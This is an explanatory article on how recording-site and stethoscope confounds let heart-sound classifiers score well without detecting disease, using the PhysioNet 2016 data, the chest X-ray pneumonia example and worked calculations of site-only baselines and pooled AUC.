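# Shortcut learning in medical audio classifiers: recording-site confounds and leave-one-site-out validation

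## What does a heart-sound classifier do, and what is a shortcut?

A heart-sound classifier is a computer program that labels a recording of a heartbeat as normal or abnormal. It is usually meant for screening. Listening to the chest with a stethoscope (auscultation) costs almost nothing, but doing it well takes long training, and many places have nobody with that training. In *Classification of Normal/Abnormal Heart Sound Recordings*, a report on a 2016 public competition to build such programs, Clifford, Liu and colleagues mention regions with as many as 50,000 patients per doctor. A phone that could identify the people who need a specialist would be very useful there.

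Researchers build these programs by collecting recordings from several hospitals and laboratories, labeling each with a diagnosis, and training a model to reproduce the diagnoses. These sites differ in their stethoscopes and rooms, and also in how many of their subjects are ill. A model can therefore score well by identifying where a recording was made, but this doesn't help at a clinic whose recordings were not in the training data.

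### What the stethoscope picks up

The heart has four valves, each of which lets blood through in one direction. When the ventricles (the two lower chambers, which do the pumping) begin to contract, the mitral and tricuspid valves shut, and the vibration produces the first heart sound, S1, the "lub". The ventricles then push blood out through the aortic and pulmonary valves, a phase called systole. When systole ends, those two valves shut and produce the second heart sound, S2, the "dub". The ventricles then relax and refill, a phase called diastole.

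Turbulent blood flow adds another sound, called a murmur, and its timing helps identify the cause. *The CirCor DigiScope Dataset* (Oliveira, Renna and colleagues, 2022) describes the common patterns. A narrowed aortic valve causes a harsh murmur that swells and fades during systole, whereas a narrowed mitral valve causes one during diastole. A hole between the ventricles often causes a murmur that lasts throughout systole. A murmur is only a clue to heart disease, because many healthy children have innocent murmurs and some people with heart disease have none.

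A phonocardiogram (PCG) is a recording of these sounds at the chest wall. Nearly all of its useful information lies below 1,000 Hz, and most of its power lies below 500 Hz. A digital recording needs at least two samples per cycle of the highest frequency to be captured, so 2,000 samples per second are enough.

Doctors usually listen to the heart at four auscultation locations, the aortic, pulmonic, tricuspid and mitral areas, each named after the valve they hear best there. A site, in this report, is the hospital, laboratory or campaign that produced a group of recordings, with its own equipment, staff and subjects. The literature uses "site" for both. The review *Accurately assessing congenital heart disease using artificial intelligence* refers to "auscultation sites", and Oliveira and colleagues look forward to "multi-site PCG analysis", by which they mean analysis of recordings from several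 spots on one chest. A model that is multi-site in that sense may have been trained on recordings from a single hospital.

### From recording to answer

*Selection of Heart Sound Segments for Synchronous Classification of Multi-channel Heart Sounds* (2026) divides the standard method into four stages, which are pre-processing, segmentation, feature extraction and classification. The sample program that the 2016 organisers gave competitors was a simple version of this. It cut each recording into S1, systole, S2 and diastole, using a statistical model of how these four states follow one another. It then computed twenty features from their timings and fed some of them to a logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of them into a probability of disease. Other systems of that generation used richer features, but engineers still designed them by hand.

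Most current systems leave that decision to training. Al Tawil, Bin Sheeha and Aburub (2026) describe a typical version in *An empirical comparison of deep CNN architectures for heart sound classification*. They start with an audio file with 2,000 samples a second and slide a window of 512 samples, about a quarter of a second, along it in steps of 256. At each position, they compute how much energy the sound has at each frequency. The results, placed side by side, form a spectrogram, a picture with time on one axis, frequency on the other, and brightness showing energy. They then group the frequencies into 64 bands spaced roughly as the human ear hears pitch, convert the energy to decibels, and pad or trim the picture to 128 columns, or about sixteen seconds.

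A convolutional neural network (CNN) processes this picture much as it would a photograph. It passes small filters over the image, each responding to a local pattern, and combines the responses over many layers into one score. If the score is above a chosen threshold, the model classifies the recording as abnormal. Some models also take the raw waveform as input. One of these is AudioFuse, which has a separate branch for each kind of input. *Strong Fused Performance Can Mask Branch Collapse in a Dual-View Heart-Sound Classifier* (Khan, Islam and Iqbal, 2026) rebuilds AudioFuse and examines its parts.

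Training adjusts the filters, which can involve millions of numbers, until the scores agree with the labels. The network gets no information about valves or other anatomy, so using any pattern that correlates with the labels will reduce the error, whether the pattern comes from the heart or the microphone.

### The two main public collections

Much of the research on heart sounds uses the collection from the PhysioNet 2016 competition, whose organisers pooled recordings from research groups around the world. The public part has 3,240 labelled recordings from six sites, lettered a to f. (Published counts differ slightly; Clifford and colleagues give 3,153.) The organisers kept another 1,277 recordings hidden for scoring, including some from two sites, g and i, for which competitors had no data. The share of abnormal recordings varies widely between sites.

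According to *Classification of Heart Sound Recordings*, the competition's web page (Liu, Springer and colleagues, 2016), normal recordings come from healthy subjects and abnormal ones from patients with a confirmed diagnosis, typically a valve defect or coronary artery disease. The organisers generally labelled every recording from a patient as abnormal. The label therefore describes the person, and the illness may not be audible in a given half-minute of sound. When it isn't, a model trained to match the label has to use some other feature of the recording.

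The download also has a problem unrelated to recording sites, which is that its "validation" folder contains copies of training recordings. Al Tawil and colleagues found 301 exact duplicates among 3,541 files. Anyone who pools all the files and splits them at random will test a model partly on recordings it was trained on.

The other collection, CirCor DigiScope, is much more uniform. It comes from two screening campaigns in Northeast Brazil, in 2014 and 2015, and has about 5,300 recordings from 1,568 subjects, most of them children. The staff used a single model of stethoscope, the Littmann 3200. *The CirCor DigiScope Phonocardiogram Dataset* (Oliveira, Renna and colleagues, 2022) describes two separate labels for each subject. One records whether an annotator who listened to the files found a murmur. The other is a cardiologist's overall judgement of normal or abnormal, based on the patient's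 history, examination and any scans. The cardiologist had no access to the digital recordings. A model trained on the murmur label and one trained on "abnormal" in the PhysioNet sense are learning different tasks, so their scores aren't directly comparable.

### How to read the scores

Suppose ten people come for screening, two with heart disease and eight without. A model gives the two ill people scores of 0.9 and 0.4. One healthy person gets 0.7, and the other seven get less than 0.3. The threshold is 0.5.

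The model flags one of the two ill people, so its sensitivity, the share of abnormal recordings flagged as abnormal, is 0.5. It passes seven of the eight healthy ones, so its specificity, the share of normal recordings passed as normal, is 0.875. The balanced score (MAcc) is the average of the two:

MAcc = (sensitivity + specificity) / 2 = (0.5 + 0.875) / 2 ≈ 0.69

Plain accuracy is eight out of ten. A rule that always answers "normal" has the same accuracy, but its balanced score is only 0.5 because it finds no one with an abnormal heart sound. The public PhysioNet recordings have almost exactly this mix, with 79.5 per cent normal, which is why Pala and Pala (2026), in *Comparing Spectrogram Front-Ends for Abnormal Heart-Sound Detection with a Convolutional Neural Network*, warn against trusting accuracy there.

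The 2016 competition ranked entries by the balanced score, but also gave them credit for answering "unsure" on recordings that the organisers had judged too noisy. The winners reached 0.86, with a sensitivity of 0.94 and a specificity of 0.78. The eighth-placed team reached 0.84, with a sensitivity of 0.73 and a specificity of 0.95. In use, the winning program would miss far fewer sick people than the eighth-placed one, but would send far more healthy people to a specialist.

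AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen abnormal recording gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one, and 0.5 is chance. The two ill and eight healthy people above make sixteen such pairs. The ill person with a score of 0.9 ranks above all eight healthy people, and the one with 0.4 ranks above seven, so the AUC is 15/16, or 0.94. This is much higher than 0.69 because the ranking is good and only the threshold is badly placed. In a collection pooled from several sites, many of the pairs compare a sick person from one site with a healthy person from another.

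### Shortcuts and confounders

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) described the problem in general terms in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. A network that recognises cows in photographs may fail on a cow at the beach, because most cows in its training pictures stood on grass and the grass was enough to identify them. In a toy experiment, they trained a small network to tell stars from moons. The stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left of the image, and the moons in the other two corners. The network learned to use position, so it did very well on new images with the same arrangement but did no better than guessing when the shapes moved.

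A shortcut is a decision rule that works on the training and test data but relies on something other than what the classifier should detect, which for a heart-sound classifier is disease. The usual way of testing cannot expose a shortcut, because researchers normally split a collection at random into a training part and a test part, so any coincidence that holds in the first also holds in the second. A classifier that relies on the coincidence can score as well as one that detects disease until both are tested on data where the coincidence is absent.

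Pala and Pala split the 3,240 PhysioNet recordings at random, reached a balanced score of 0.916, and rated their model above the 2016 winner, which scored 0.86. The scores don't support that ranking because the two models were tested differently. Pala and Pala's test recordings came from the same six sites as their training recordings, and possibly from some of the same people. The winner was tested on hidden recordings from new subjects, including some from two unseen sites.

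A model can learn a shortcut when the data contain a confounder, a third factor associated with both the model's input and the correct answer. Recording site affects how a recording sounds, and it is also associated with the diagnosis when some sites contributed mostly patients and others mostly healthy volunteers. This association between site and diagnosis is called a site confound, and it lets a model use site as a proxy for disease. The confound is a property of the dataset, and anyone can measure it from a list of sites and labels. That measurement doesn't show whether a particular model exploits the confound, which is harder to determine.

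### The hospital in the X-ray

The standard medical example comes from chest X-rays. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, gathered 158,323 images from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a hospital network in Indiana. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2 per cent of the Mount Sinai images, against 1.2 per cent at the NIH and 1.0 per cent in Indiana. Part of the gap was real, since most Mount Sinai images showed inpatients too ill to go to the radiology department. Part of it came from looser labelling. They trained one network on each of the two large sources and one on both, with these AUCs:

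| Training images | Test: NIH | Test: Mount Sinai | Test: both pooled | Test: Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both hospitals scored 0.931 on their pooled images, but within each hospital it did no better than a network trained on that hospital alone. The pooled score is high because in roughly three quarters of the image pairs used to calculate it, the pneumonia image came from Mount Sinai and the clear one from the NIH. A model can get all of those pairs right by ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image. Zech and colleagues tried a rule that did only that, without using the images' content, and it scored 0.861.

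This shows how much a network could gain by identifying the hospital. To test whether networks did this, the team built training sets with equal numbers of patients from Mount Sinai and the NIH and the same overall rate of pneumonia, and varied only how the cases were divided between the two. With a pneumonia rate of 5 per cent at each, the AUC was 0.739 on pooled test images and 0.732 on images from Indiana. With rates of 9.9 per cent at Mount Sinai and 0.1 per cent at the NIH, it rose to 0.899 on the pooled images and fell to 0.641 on those from Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 images there showed pneumonia, but the pattern is hard to explain unless the networks used the hospital to predict pneumonia.

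The network had learned something about pneumonia, though less than the pooled score suggested. Its AUC of 0.8 within Mount Sinai, or in Indiana, is well above chance, so Geirhos and colleagues go too far when they write that it managed its predictions "without learning much about pneumonia at all". Even the within-hospital scores may be slightly inflated, because Mount Sinai's wards and emergency department used scanners from different manufacturers, a network could tell images from the two apart without a single error, and pneumonia was more common on the wards.

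Some shortcuts would still work at another hospital. Zech and colleagues give the example of a collapsed lung, which doctors treat with a chest tube. A model that detects the tube may do well wherever doctors use tubes but still miss the untreated patients who need the diagnosis.

The network recognised hospitals partly by a small metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right, but it could also do so without the token. When the team divided NIH images into 49 regions, the network could identify the source with at least 95 per cent certainty from any one of about 36 of them, on average. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) still lists text markers and left-right labels among the cues that inflate scores on public X-ray collections. In *Feature-level Site Leakage Reduction for Cross-Hospital Chest X-ray Transfer*,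 Bouaziz and Chebouba (2026) trained a network on X-rays from two sources without giving it any diagnoses. A simple classifier could identify the source from the network's internal features 98.9 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

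## How does a recording reveal where it was made?

The X-ray networks could recognise a hospital from most patches of an image. Nearly every second of a heart-sound recording carries similar evidence of the recording site, and most of it probably comes from the stethoscope. Each stethoscope model passes some frequencies better than others, in the same way for every heartbeat.

### From the chest to the file

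Before the sound of a closing valve reaches a file, it passes through the chest wall, the stethoscope's diaphragm and microphone, and the electronics. Noise joins it along the way. In symbols:

y = h * x + n

Here x is the sound the heart makes, y is the recording and n is the noise. The impulse response, h, is the output the whole chain would give for a single sharp click. The star stands for convolution. A digital sound is a list of numbers, and each number acts as a tiny click that produces a copy of h, scaled by that number. The sum of these overlapping copies is h * x.

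Convolution is simpler to follow in terms of frequency, because there it becomes multiplication. If H is how strongly the chain passes a given frequency, and noise is low enough to ignore, the power of the recording at that frequency is |Y|² = |H|² |X|². Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log |Y|² = log |H|² + log |X|²

Most classifiers work from spectrograms in decibels, a logarithmic scale, so the recording chain's effect on each frequency band appears as a fixed amount added to that band. For example, two stethoscopes might pass sound equally well at 100 Hz, while at 300 Hz one passes half the power (a loss of 3 decibels) and the other a tenth (a loss of 10). For the same heart, the second device's spectrogram is then 7 decibels lower in every column of the 300 Hz row, both during and between beats. Hearts and chests also vary, so a single row could be misleading, but a device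 leaves a pattern across all the rows. A network can detect that pattern with little more than an average of each row.

Azam, Ansari and colleagues (2021), in *Heart Sound Classification Considering Additive Noise and Convolutional Distortion*, work through the case with noise. They assume that the noise enters ahead of the stethoscope, as breathing and voices do, so the device filters it along with the heart sound. They also assume that the device's response stays the same throughout and is shorter than the stretch of sound under analysis, and that noise and heart sound are uncorrelated. For each band, this gives:

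log |Y|² = log |H|² + log (|X|² + |N|²)

The device's effect is still a separate constant, but the noise is inside the same logarithm as the heart sound, so subtraction can't separate them. The same is true of mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs), a compact summary of the spectrum that many heart-sound systems use, because the extra step that produces them is linear and so turns one constant pattern into another.

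### What normalisation removes

Subtracting each band's average over the recording completely removes the device's constant contribution, log |H|². Speech engineers have long done this to make systems less sensitive to the microphone. But the subtraction also removes the heart's average spectrum. A murmur that lasts through much of the cardiac cycle raises the average in its band, so some of the evidence of disease is lost too.

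Subtracting an average does not remove the effect of background noise. Suppose that in one band the heart's power is 100 during a beat and 1 between beats. With background noise of 0.1, the beat is 19.6 decibels above the gap. With noise of 10, it is only 10 decibels above. The subtraction shifts both levels by the same amount, so a model could still use the difference between them to tell a quiet laboratory from a busy ward.

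Many systems normalise only the waveform, which removes less of the device's effect. For example, *TopSeg* (2025), a program that finds S1 and S2 in a recording, keeps frequencies from 20 to 200 Hz, then subtracts the recording's mean and divides by its standard deviation. The division removes differences in overall loudness, including those caused by the volume setting. But it scales every frequency by the same factor, so the device's pattern across frequencies remains between 20 and 200 Hz.

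The narrow band does remove the device's effects above 200 Hz. This suits a program that only has to find the two main heart sounds, but a disease classifier would lose useful information. *Towards Domain Invariant Heart Sound Abnormality Detection using Learnable Filterbanks* (Humayun, Ghaffarzadegan and colleagues, 2019) reports that, in spectra from site a, recordings with benign murmurs had extra power between 300 and 500 Hz.

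Another common method scales each recording so that its highest peak has a fixed height. *Diffusion-Based Heart Sound Generation* (2026) notes that this removes differences in amplitude that may help doctors judge a recording. Scaling can also add a new trace of the recording conditions, because if someone knocks the stethoscope, that sound sets the peak and the heartbeats come out quiet. When a sound is too strong for the electronics, its peaks come out flat, which is called clipping. Neither method repairs this, because rescaling changes the height of the peaks but not their shape.

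Differences in bandwidth between devices are harder to remove than differences in loudness. The organisers of the 2016 competition converted every file to 2,000 samples a second, which removes everything above 1,000 Hz but can't restore what a device had already lost. If one stethoscope passes almost nothing above 600 Hz, the top of its spectrogram stays nearly empty after conversion, while another device's files may show faint noise up to 1,000 Hz. The problem gets worse when researchers combine collections. CirCor recordings have 4,000 samples a second, so they can contain sound up to 2,000 Hz. Khan and colleagues convert both collections to 22,050 samples a second, and 69.6 per cent of the frequency bands in their PhysioNet spectrograms lie entirely above 1,000 Hz, where those files have no content. A single model trained on both collections this way could separate them by whether there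 was any sound between 1,000 and 2,000 Hz.

The length of a recording can also reveal its source if sites recorded for different lengths of time. PhysioNet files last from 5.3 seconds to just over two minutes. Padding a short file leaves a blank strip in the spectrogram, and looping it, as *TopSeg* does to reach ten seconds, leaves an exact repeat. Khan and colleagues avoid both by using only the first five seconds of every file, but this limits the model's input to a few heartbeats.

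Background hum from mains electricity could also reveal where a recording was made. The mains frequency is 60 Hz in the United States, where site a is, and 50 Hz in the countries of the other five public sites. Any hum in the recordings would distinguish site a from the rest, and a filter that keeps 20 to 200 Hz would not remove it. It is unclear whether the recordings contain much hum. Shariat Panah, Hines and McKeever (2022), in *Exploring the impact of noise and degradations on heart sound classification models*, note that the collection comes with no information on the type or strength of its noise.

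Some traces of the recording site come from the subjects. The PhysioNet recordings come from children and adults, cover up to nine auscultation locations, and have heart rates from 35 to 159 beats a minute. A site that recorded mostly children would stand out by its fast heartbeats, and one that recorded mostly at the mitral area would stand out by a relatively loud S1. Normalising the audio's level or spectrum does not remove these differences.

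### The equipment at each site

*An open access database for the evaluation of heart sound algorithms*, the article that introduced the PhysioNet collection, documents the sensors and original sampling frequencies of its sources. Humayun and colleagues list the settings and devices behind the public recordings:

| Site | Source | Setting | Device |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | Massachusetts Institute of Technology, US | Home visits and hospital | Welch Allyn Meditron |
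| b | Aalborg University, Denmark | Hospital | 3M Littmann E4000 |
| c | Aristotle University of Thessaloniki, Greece | Hospital | AUDIOSCOPE |
| d | University of Haute Alsace, France | Hospital and laboratory | Infral Corp. prototype |
| e, ill subjects | Dalian University of Technology, China | Hospital | 3M Littmann |
| e, healthy subjects | Dalian University of Technology, China | Laboratory | MLT201 or a piezoelectric sensor |
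| f | Shiraz University, Iran | Hospital | JABES |

Littmann is the only make of device used at more than one site (b and e), so a model that can identify the device can nearly always identify the site.

Site e is the most worrying entry. Its healthy subjects were in a university laboratory, its patients were in a hospital, and the two groups had different sensors. Humayun and colleagues counted 1,867 recordings from the laboratory, all normal, and 151 usable ones from the hospital, all abnormal, so device and room predict the diagnosis perfectly. Comparing ill and healthy people from one site would normally cancel the effect of equipment, but at site e the equipment differs between the two groups. The patients also had coronary artery disease, which usually causes no murmur that a doctor can hear, so a model could separate the groups much more easily by differences between the microphones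 than by signs of the disease.

The site e laboratory supplied about three quarters of the normal recordings in the public collection. When Humayun and colleagues rebuilt the network from the winning 2016 entry and tested it on held-out recordings, it correctly classified every recording from site e and 40 to 71 per cent of those from sites a to d. They attributed the difference to site e's large share of the training data, but the change of equipment could also explain it. Sites a and d also combine two settings, and the same problem would arise there if healthy and ill subjects were divided unevenly between the settings.

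The mixture of sources would protect against confounding if each stethoscope had recorded healthy and ill people in similar proportions, but at site e, none of the three sensors recorded both. *Enhanced heart sound classification using Mel frequency cepstral coefficients* nevertheless states that potential confounders "are not a concern" in this collection, because it includes many ages, nationalities, places and stethoscopes. The organisers, Liu and colleagues, were more careful. They kept each of two source databases entirely in either the training or the test data, partly to reduce overfitting to the recording methods.

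### Can a program tell the sites apart?

In *Exploring Composite Dataset Biases for Heart Sound Classification*, Panah, Hines and McKeever (2020) used a small set of spectral features to identify which part of the PhysioNet collection a recording came from, with 98 per cent accuracy. Labelling every recording "site e" would be correct for about 65 per cent of the public recordings. Panah et al. concluded that the sensors were "likely the main cause".

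Humayun and colleagues found a similar result with a much larger set of features. They used a standard tool from speech research that measures properties such as loudness and spectral shape many times a second, then summarises each one over the whole recording, producing 6,373 numbers per recording. They applied it to the PhysioNet files and to a separate collection from a hospital in Shenzhen, and plotted the results with t-SNE, which draws a flat map with similar recordings close together. The recordings clustered visibly by stethoscope, and none of the clusters corresponded to the difference between normal and abnormal hearts. The team concluded that the device influenced these features more than the heart's condition did.

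Such maps can exaggerate the gaps between groups, so the accompanying numbers deserve more weight. A decision tree, which classifies by applying a series of yes-or-no tests to the features, identified the device correctly 95.1 per cent of the time. That figure and the 98 per cent may both be slightly too high, because a program can identify the device by recognising the person if that person's recordings appear in both the training and test sets. This overlap is hard to prevent, since the site e laboratory made nearly eleven recordings per healthy subject on average and the public files carry no patient identifiers.

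Humayun and colleagues also ran a test that is less open to this objection. They used an algorithm called k-means to sort the recordings into eight groups by similarity, without using device labels. The agreement between these groups and the actual devices was 0.64, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In earlier work, the same team had trained an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and rebuild its input, on the PhysioNet and Shenzhen recordings without diagnoses. The features it learned separated the two collections but not the healthy from the ill.

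Showing that the sensor is responsible is harder, because the room, staff and subjects also change from site to site. Humayun and colleagues assumed that the sensor accounted for most of the difference. The best hint in their results comes from site e, where k-means split the healthy subjects' recordings into two groups. These subjects were all recorded in the same laboratory, but each with one of two sensors, which would explain the split. Nobody can check this from the public files, because the collection doesn't specify which sensor made each recording.

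At least one study reports devices that were hard to tell apart. *Identification of decompensation episodes in chronic heart failure patients* combines recordings of 21 patients made with a Littmann 3200 and 16 made with an Eko DUO. After preprocessing, a principal component analysis showed only small differences between the two, and the researchers treated them as one dataset. A classifier might still be able to tell the devices apart, because principal component analysis finds the directions in which recordings vary most, and a device could leave a trace that is small by that measure but consistent enough to use.

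The study's design is a better defence. The team recorded its patients on admission with worsening heart failure and again on discharge, so each device contributed recordings of both conditions. Identifying the device would therefore give a classifier almost no information about the patient's condition.

### Why training favours the easy cue

The device affects every second of a recording, whereas a murmur may be faint, brief or missing. Many programs make this imbalance worse by cutting recordings into short pieces and giving each piece the label of the whole. The microphone's pattern is as clear in a short piece as in a long one, but a piece labelled abnormal may not contain the intermittent murmur. *Diffusion-Based Heart Sound Generation*, which used four-second pieces, lists such missing murmurs among the likely sources of error. Doctors in that study had little confidence when judging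 abnormality from such short clips.

Murmurs also vary in shape and timing, and noise can resemble them. Humayun and colleagues show a normal recording in which breathing has the shape of a diastolic murmur. A network can learn to recognize the device by averaging over time, but to learn murmurs it has to detect several patterns and link each to its place in the cardiac cycle.

Training then favours whichever cue the network learns first. Each example usually changes the network's weights in proportion to the gap between the predicted probability and the correct answer. At the start, the network gives an abnormal recording a probability of about 0.5, so the gap is 0.5. Suppose it then learns to recognise a device used mostly on patients, and the probability rises to 0.9. The gap is now 0.1, so a murmur in the same recording has only a fifth of its former influence on the weights. Recordings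 where the device points to the wrong answer still have a large influence, because their gap is 0.9. How much the network learns about the heart therefore depends largely on how many of these recordings the training data contain.

Site e's own recordings provide none. Site b's may provide some, because its staff used a Littmann on healthy people as well as patients, but only if the two sites' Littmanns sound alike.

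Azam and colleagues are more optimistic, arguing that a convolutional network trained on enough data will learn to disregard an additive disturbance, including the constant that a stethoscope adds to a log spectrum. Their derivation assumes that the disturbance is independent of the disease, so that its effects average out to zero. The two are not independent in the PhysioNet collection, where Khan and colleagues predicted the diagnosis from the site alone with an AUC of 0.79 on their split of the data. The disturbance there carries information about the label, and more data of the same kind would only make the association easier to learn.

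All this makes a shortcut likely, but being able to identify the site from a recording doesn't prove that a disease classifier uses that information. Humayun and colleagues trained the decision tree specifically to identify devices. A network trained on diagnoses could have the same information available and give it little weight. Researchers needed a separate experiment to show that the chest X-ray networks did use information about the hospital.

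Humayun and colleagues applied Grad-CAM, which estimates which parts of an input contributed most to a network's output, to their copy of the 2016 winner, a heart-sound network. For a patient with a narrowed aortic valve, the network responded to recording noise during diastole, although the murmur was in systole. For a healthy subject from site e, it responded to noise, or to the absence of any pattern, between the heart sounds. They show only three recordings, too few to tell how often the network relied on noise. Noise in one recording also needn't identify a site.

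## How much can a model score by knowing only the site?

The score a model can get from the site alone depends only on how many normal and abnormal recordings each site supplied, so calculating it requires no audio or neural network. This is much easier than working out how much a shortcut adds to a score, which heat maps of three recordings can't show.

### Six sites and their patients

The table gives the counts for the public recordings. The last column comes from a list of diagnoses published by PhysioNet, the online archive that hosts the collection.

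| Site | Abnormal | Normal | Share abnormal | Conditions listed besides "normal" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 292 | 117 | 71.4% | Mitral valve prolapse, aortic disease, innocent murmurs, miscellaneous |
| b | 104 | 386 | 21.2% | Coronary artery disease |
| c | 24 | 7 | 77.4% | Leaking mitral valve, narrowed aortic valve |
| d | 28 | 27 | 50.9% | Unspecified |
| e | 183 | 1,958 | 8.5% | Coronary artery disease |
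| f | 34 | 80 | 29.8% | Unspecified |
| All | 665 | 2,575 | 20.5% | |

*Heart sound classification based on improved mel-frequency spectral coefficients* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) prints the same counts with the two column headings swapped, so four fifths of the collection appears to be abnormal. The organisers' own figures, reported by Clifford and colleagues, show that the collection is mostly normal, although site a is mostly abnormal.

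The organisers also inspected the recordings by hand and moved the noisy ones into a third category, "unsure". A chart in *Recent advances in heart sound analysis* (Clifford, Liu and colleagues, 2017) shows 572 abnormal, 2,303 normal and 278 unsure recordings in the public data. That is 87 fewer than in the table, and all 87 are missing from site e. The calculations below use the table unless they mention these hand-checked labels.

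These proportions were unplanned, because the organisers gathered databases that seven research teams in seven countries had recorded independently over more than a decade. Some teams had recorded mostly patients and others mostly healthy people. At site d, the healthy subjects were 19 adults aged 18 to 40 and six volunteers from MARS500, a simulated Mars mission. Site e has almost eleven normal recordings for every abnormal one, partly because its team recorded the same people repeatedly. It supplied 47 per cent of the subjects but 65 per cent of the recordings.

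The sites differ in the kind of illness as well as the amount. Sites a and c contributed recordings from patients with valve disease, which often causes a murmur. Sites b and e contributed recordings from patients with coronary artery disease, which usually doesn't, and these patients account for 287 of the 665 abnormal recordings. The label "abnormal" therefore covers different diseases at sites a and e, and a model that has learned to detect one may be useless for the other.

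### A rule that never hears the recording

A program that knows only a recording's site letter can get 85.4 per cent of recordings right by giving each one its site's more common label. It calls everything from sites a, c and d abnormal and everything from b, e and f normal, which correctly labels 344 abnormal and 2,424 normal recordings, or 2,768 out of 3,240. Always answering "normal" gives 79.5 per cent. A real model would have to work out the site letter from the sound, which Panah, Hines and McKeever's program did with 98 per cent accuracy.

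Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) cover 104 papers that used this collection in *Review of Phonocardiogram Signal Analysis* and cite accuracies as high as 99.8 per cent. They consider a review timely because several methods have passed 95 per cent. Predicting from the recording site alone already gives 85.4 per cent, so that is a better baseline for these figures than the 50 per cent of a coin toss.

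Accuracy flatters rules that usually answer "normal", so the balanced score is a better guide. Flagging a whole site as abnormal raises sensitivity by that site's share of all abnormal recordings, and lowers specificity by its share of all normal ones. Flagging site b is barely worthwhile, since it has 15.6 per cent of the abnormal recordings and 15.0 per cent of the normal ones. Flagging site e would be a bad mistake, since it has 27.5 per cent of the abnormal recordings and 76.0 per cent of the normal ones. The best site-only rule therefore flags everything except site e:

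sensitivity = 482 / 665 = 0.725

specificity = 1,958 / 2,575 = 0.760

balanced score = (0.725 + 0.760) / 2 = 0.74

The organisers' sample program scored 0.71 on the public data in ten-fold cross-validation, which divides the recordings into ten parts and tests on each part after training on the other nine. So a program that analysed the timing of every heartbeat did slightly worse than the rule that used only the recording site. The comparison isn't exact, because the organisers used a selection of 472 abnormal and 472 normal recordings and left out the "unsure" ones. On the hand-checked labels, the site-only rule scores 0.76, a little higher than before. The organisers offered their program as example code and warned that it wasn't meant to be a good classifier.

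The rule does less well on the competition's hidden recordings. Flagging everything except site e scores 0.69 on the 153 abnormal and 985 normal recordings that aren't noisy. The winning entry scored 0.86 on the full hidden set, so the site letter alone can't account for its result.

To compute an AUC, the rule has to rank recordings instead of sorting them into two groups. It ranks them by their site's share of abnormal cases, with site c first, then a, d, f, b and e. Two recordings from the same site tie, and a tie counts as half a correct pair, which gives an AUC of 0.786. Khan and colleagues measured 0.787 on their own split of the data. Close agreement is expected because they kept the proportions of sites and labels the same in both parts of the split. In response to their result, they treated absolute scores with caution and based their main claims on comparisons between models tested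 on identical recordings.

A program that detects murmurs perfectly but uses no other information would do no better on this collection than one that knows only the site letter. Assume, generously, that every abnormal recording from sites a, c, d and f contains a murmur and no normal recording does. The program would rank those 378 abnormal recordings above every normal one, but it could only guess about the 287 from coronary patients. Its AUC would be (378 + 287/2) / 665, or 0.784, compared with 0.786 for the site letter alone.

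A model can also reach scores of this size with very little learning. Khan and colleagues took the part of their network that processes spectrograms, with its weights still random, and fed its output to a logistic regression, which predicted the diagnosis with an AUC of 0.790. Random filters preserve coarse properties of a spectrogram, and those would be enough to identify many of the devices. The regression may have relied only on the site, but sick and healthy hearts could also differ in coarse ways, and two models with similar AUCs can produce quite different rankings.

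### Splitting the AUC into two kinds of pair

An AUC is a count of pairs, so it is possible to separate the comparisons in which site could help from those in which it couldn't. The public collection has 665 × 2,575 = 1,712,375 pairs of one abnormal and one normal recording. For each site, the number of pairs with both members from that site is its abnormal count times its normal count. Site a, for example, has 292 × 117 = 34,164. Adding up the six sites gives 436,266 pairs, or 25.5 per cent of the total. The pooled AUC is therefore a weighted average:

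pooled AUC = 0.255 × within-site AUC + 0.745 × between-site AUC

Here the between-site AUC is the share of correct answers among pairs whose two recordings come from different sites. A model that knows only the site has a within-site AUC of exactly 0.5, because it can't distinguish two recordings from the same place. All its success comes from the other pairs, which fall into two groups:

| Pair of recordings | Number | Share of all pairs |
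|---|---|---|
| Abnormal one comes from the site with more illness | 1,128,524 | 65.9% |
| Both come from the same site | 436,266 | 25.5% |
| Abnormal one comes from the site with less illness | 147,585 | 8.6% |

Ranking by site gets the first row right and the last row wrong. Now suppose a model ranks by site first and uses the heart sound only to put each site's recordings in order. The first and last rows stay as they were, so the heart sound can affect only the middle one:

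pooled AUC = 0.659 + 0.255 × within-site AUC

A model that ranks recordings by site first and guesses within each site has a pooled AUC of 0.786, the same as the site-only rule. With a within-site AUC of 0.8, its pooled AUC is 0.863. With perfect diagnosis within every site, it reaches 0.914, the maximum for any ranking that puts site first. Going from guessing to perfect diagnosis within sites thus adds less than 0.13 to the pooled AUC. Two models with pooled AUCs of 0.85 and 0.87 may therefore differ a good deal in how well they detect disease, or only in how well they recognise sites.

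### What a score of 0.94 leaves open

Khan and colleagues' full model reached a pooled AUC of 0.94 on held-out recordings. On data with the proportions of the public collection, ranking by site letter alone gives 0.914, so a model that scores 0.94 must be doing something more. That score doesn't show that the model can tell sick people from healthy ones at every site, again because of site e.

Site e supplies 358,314 pairs of its own, which is 20.9 per cent of all pairs and 82 per cent of the same-site ones. Suppose a model ranks every other pair correctly, including all pairs that compare site e with another site. Then:

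pooled AUC = 1 − 0.209 × (1 − AUC at site e)

Setting the left side to 0.94 gives an AUC at site e of 0.71. The model could produce this result by ranking all the recordings from site e above every healthy person elsewhere and below every patient elsewhere, but ordering them poorly among themselves. If it ordered them at random, the pooled AUC would still be 0.895, although two thirds of the recordings come from site e. These are the most extreme cases the arithmetic allows, and nothing suggests that Khan and colleagues' model is one of them, but the pooled score alone can't rule them out.

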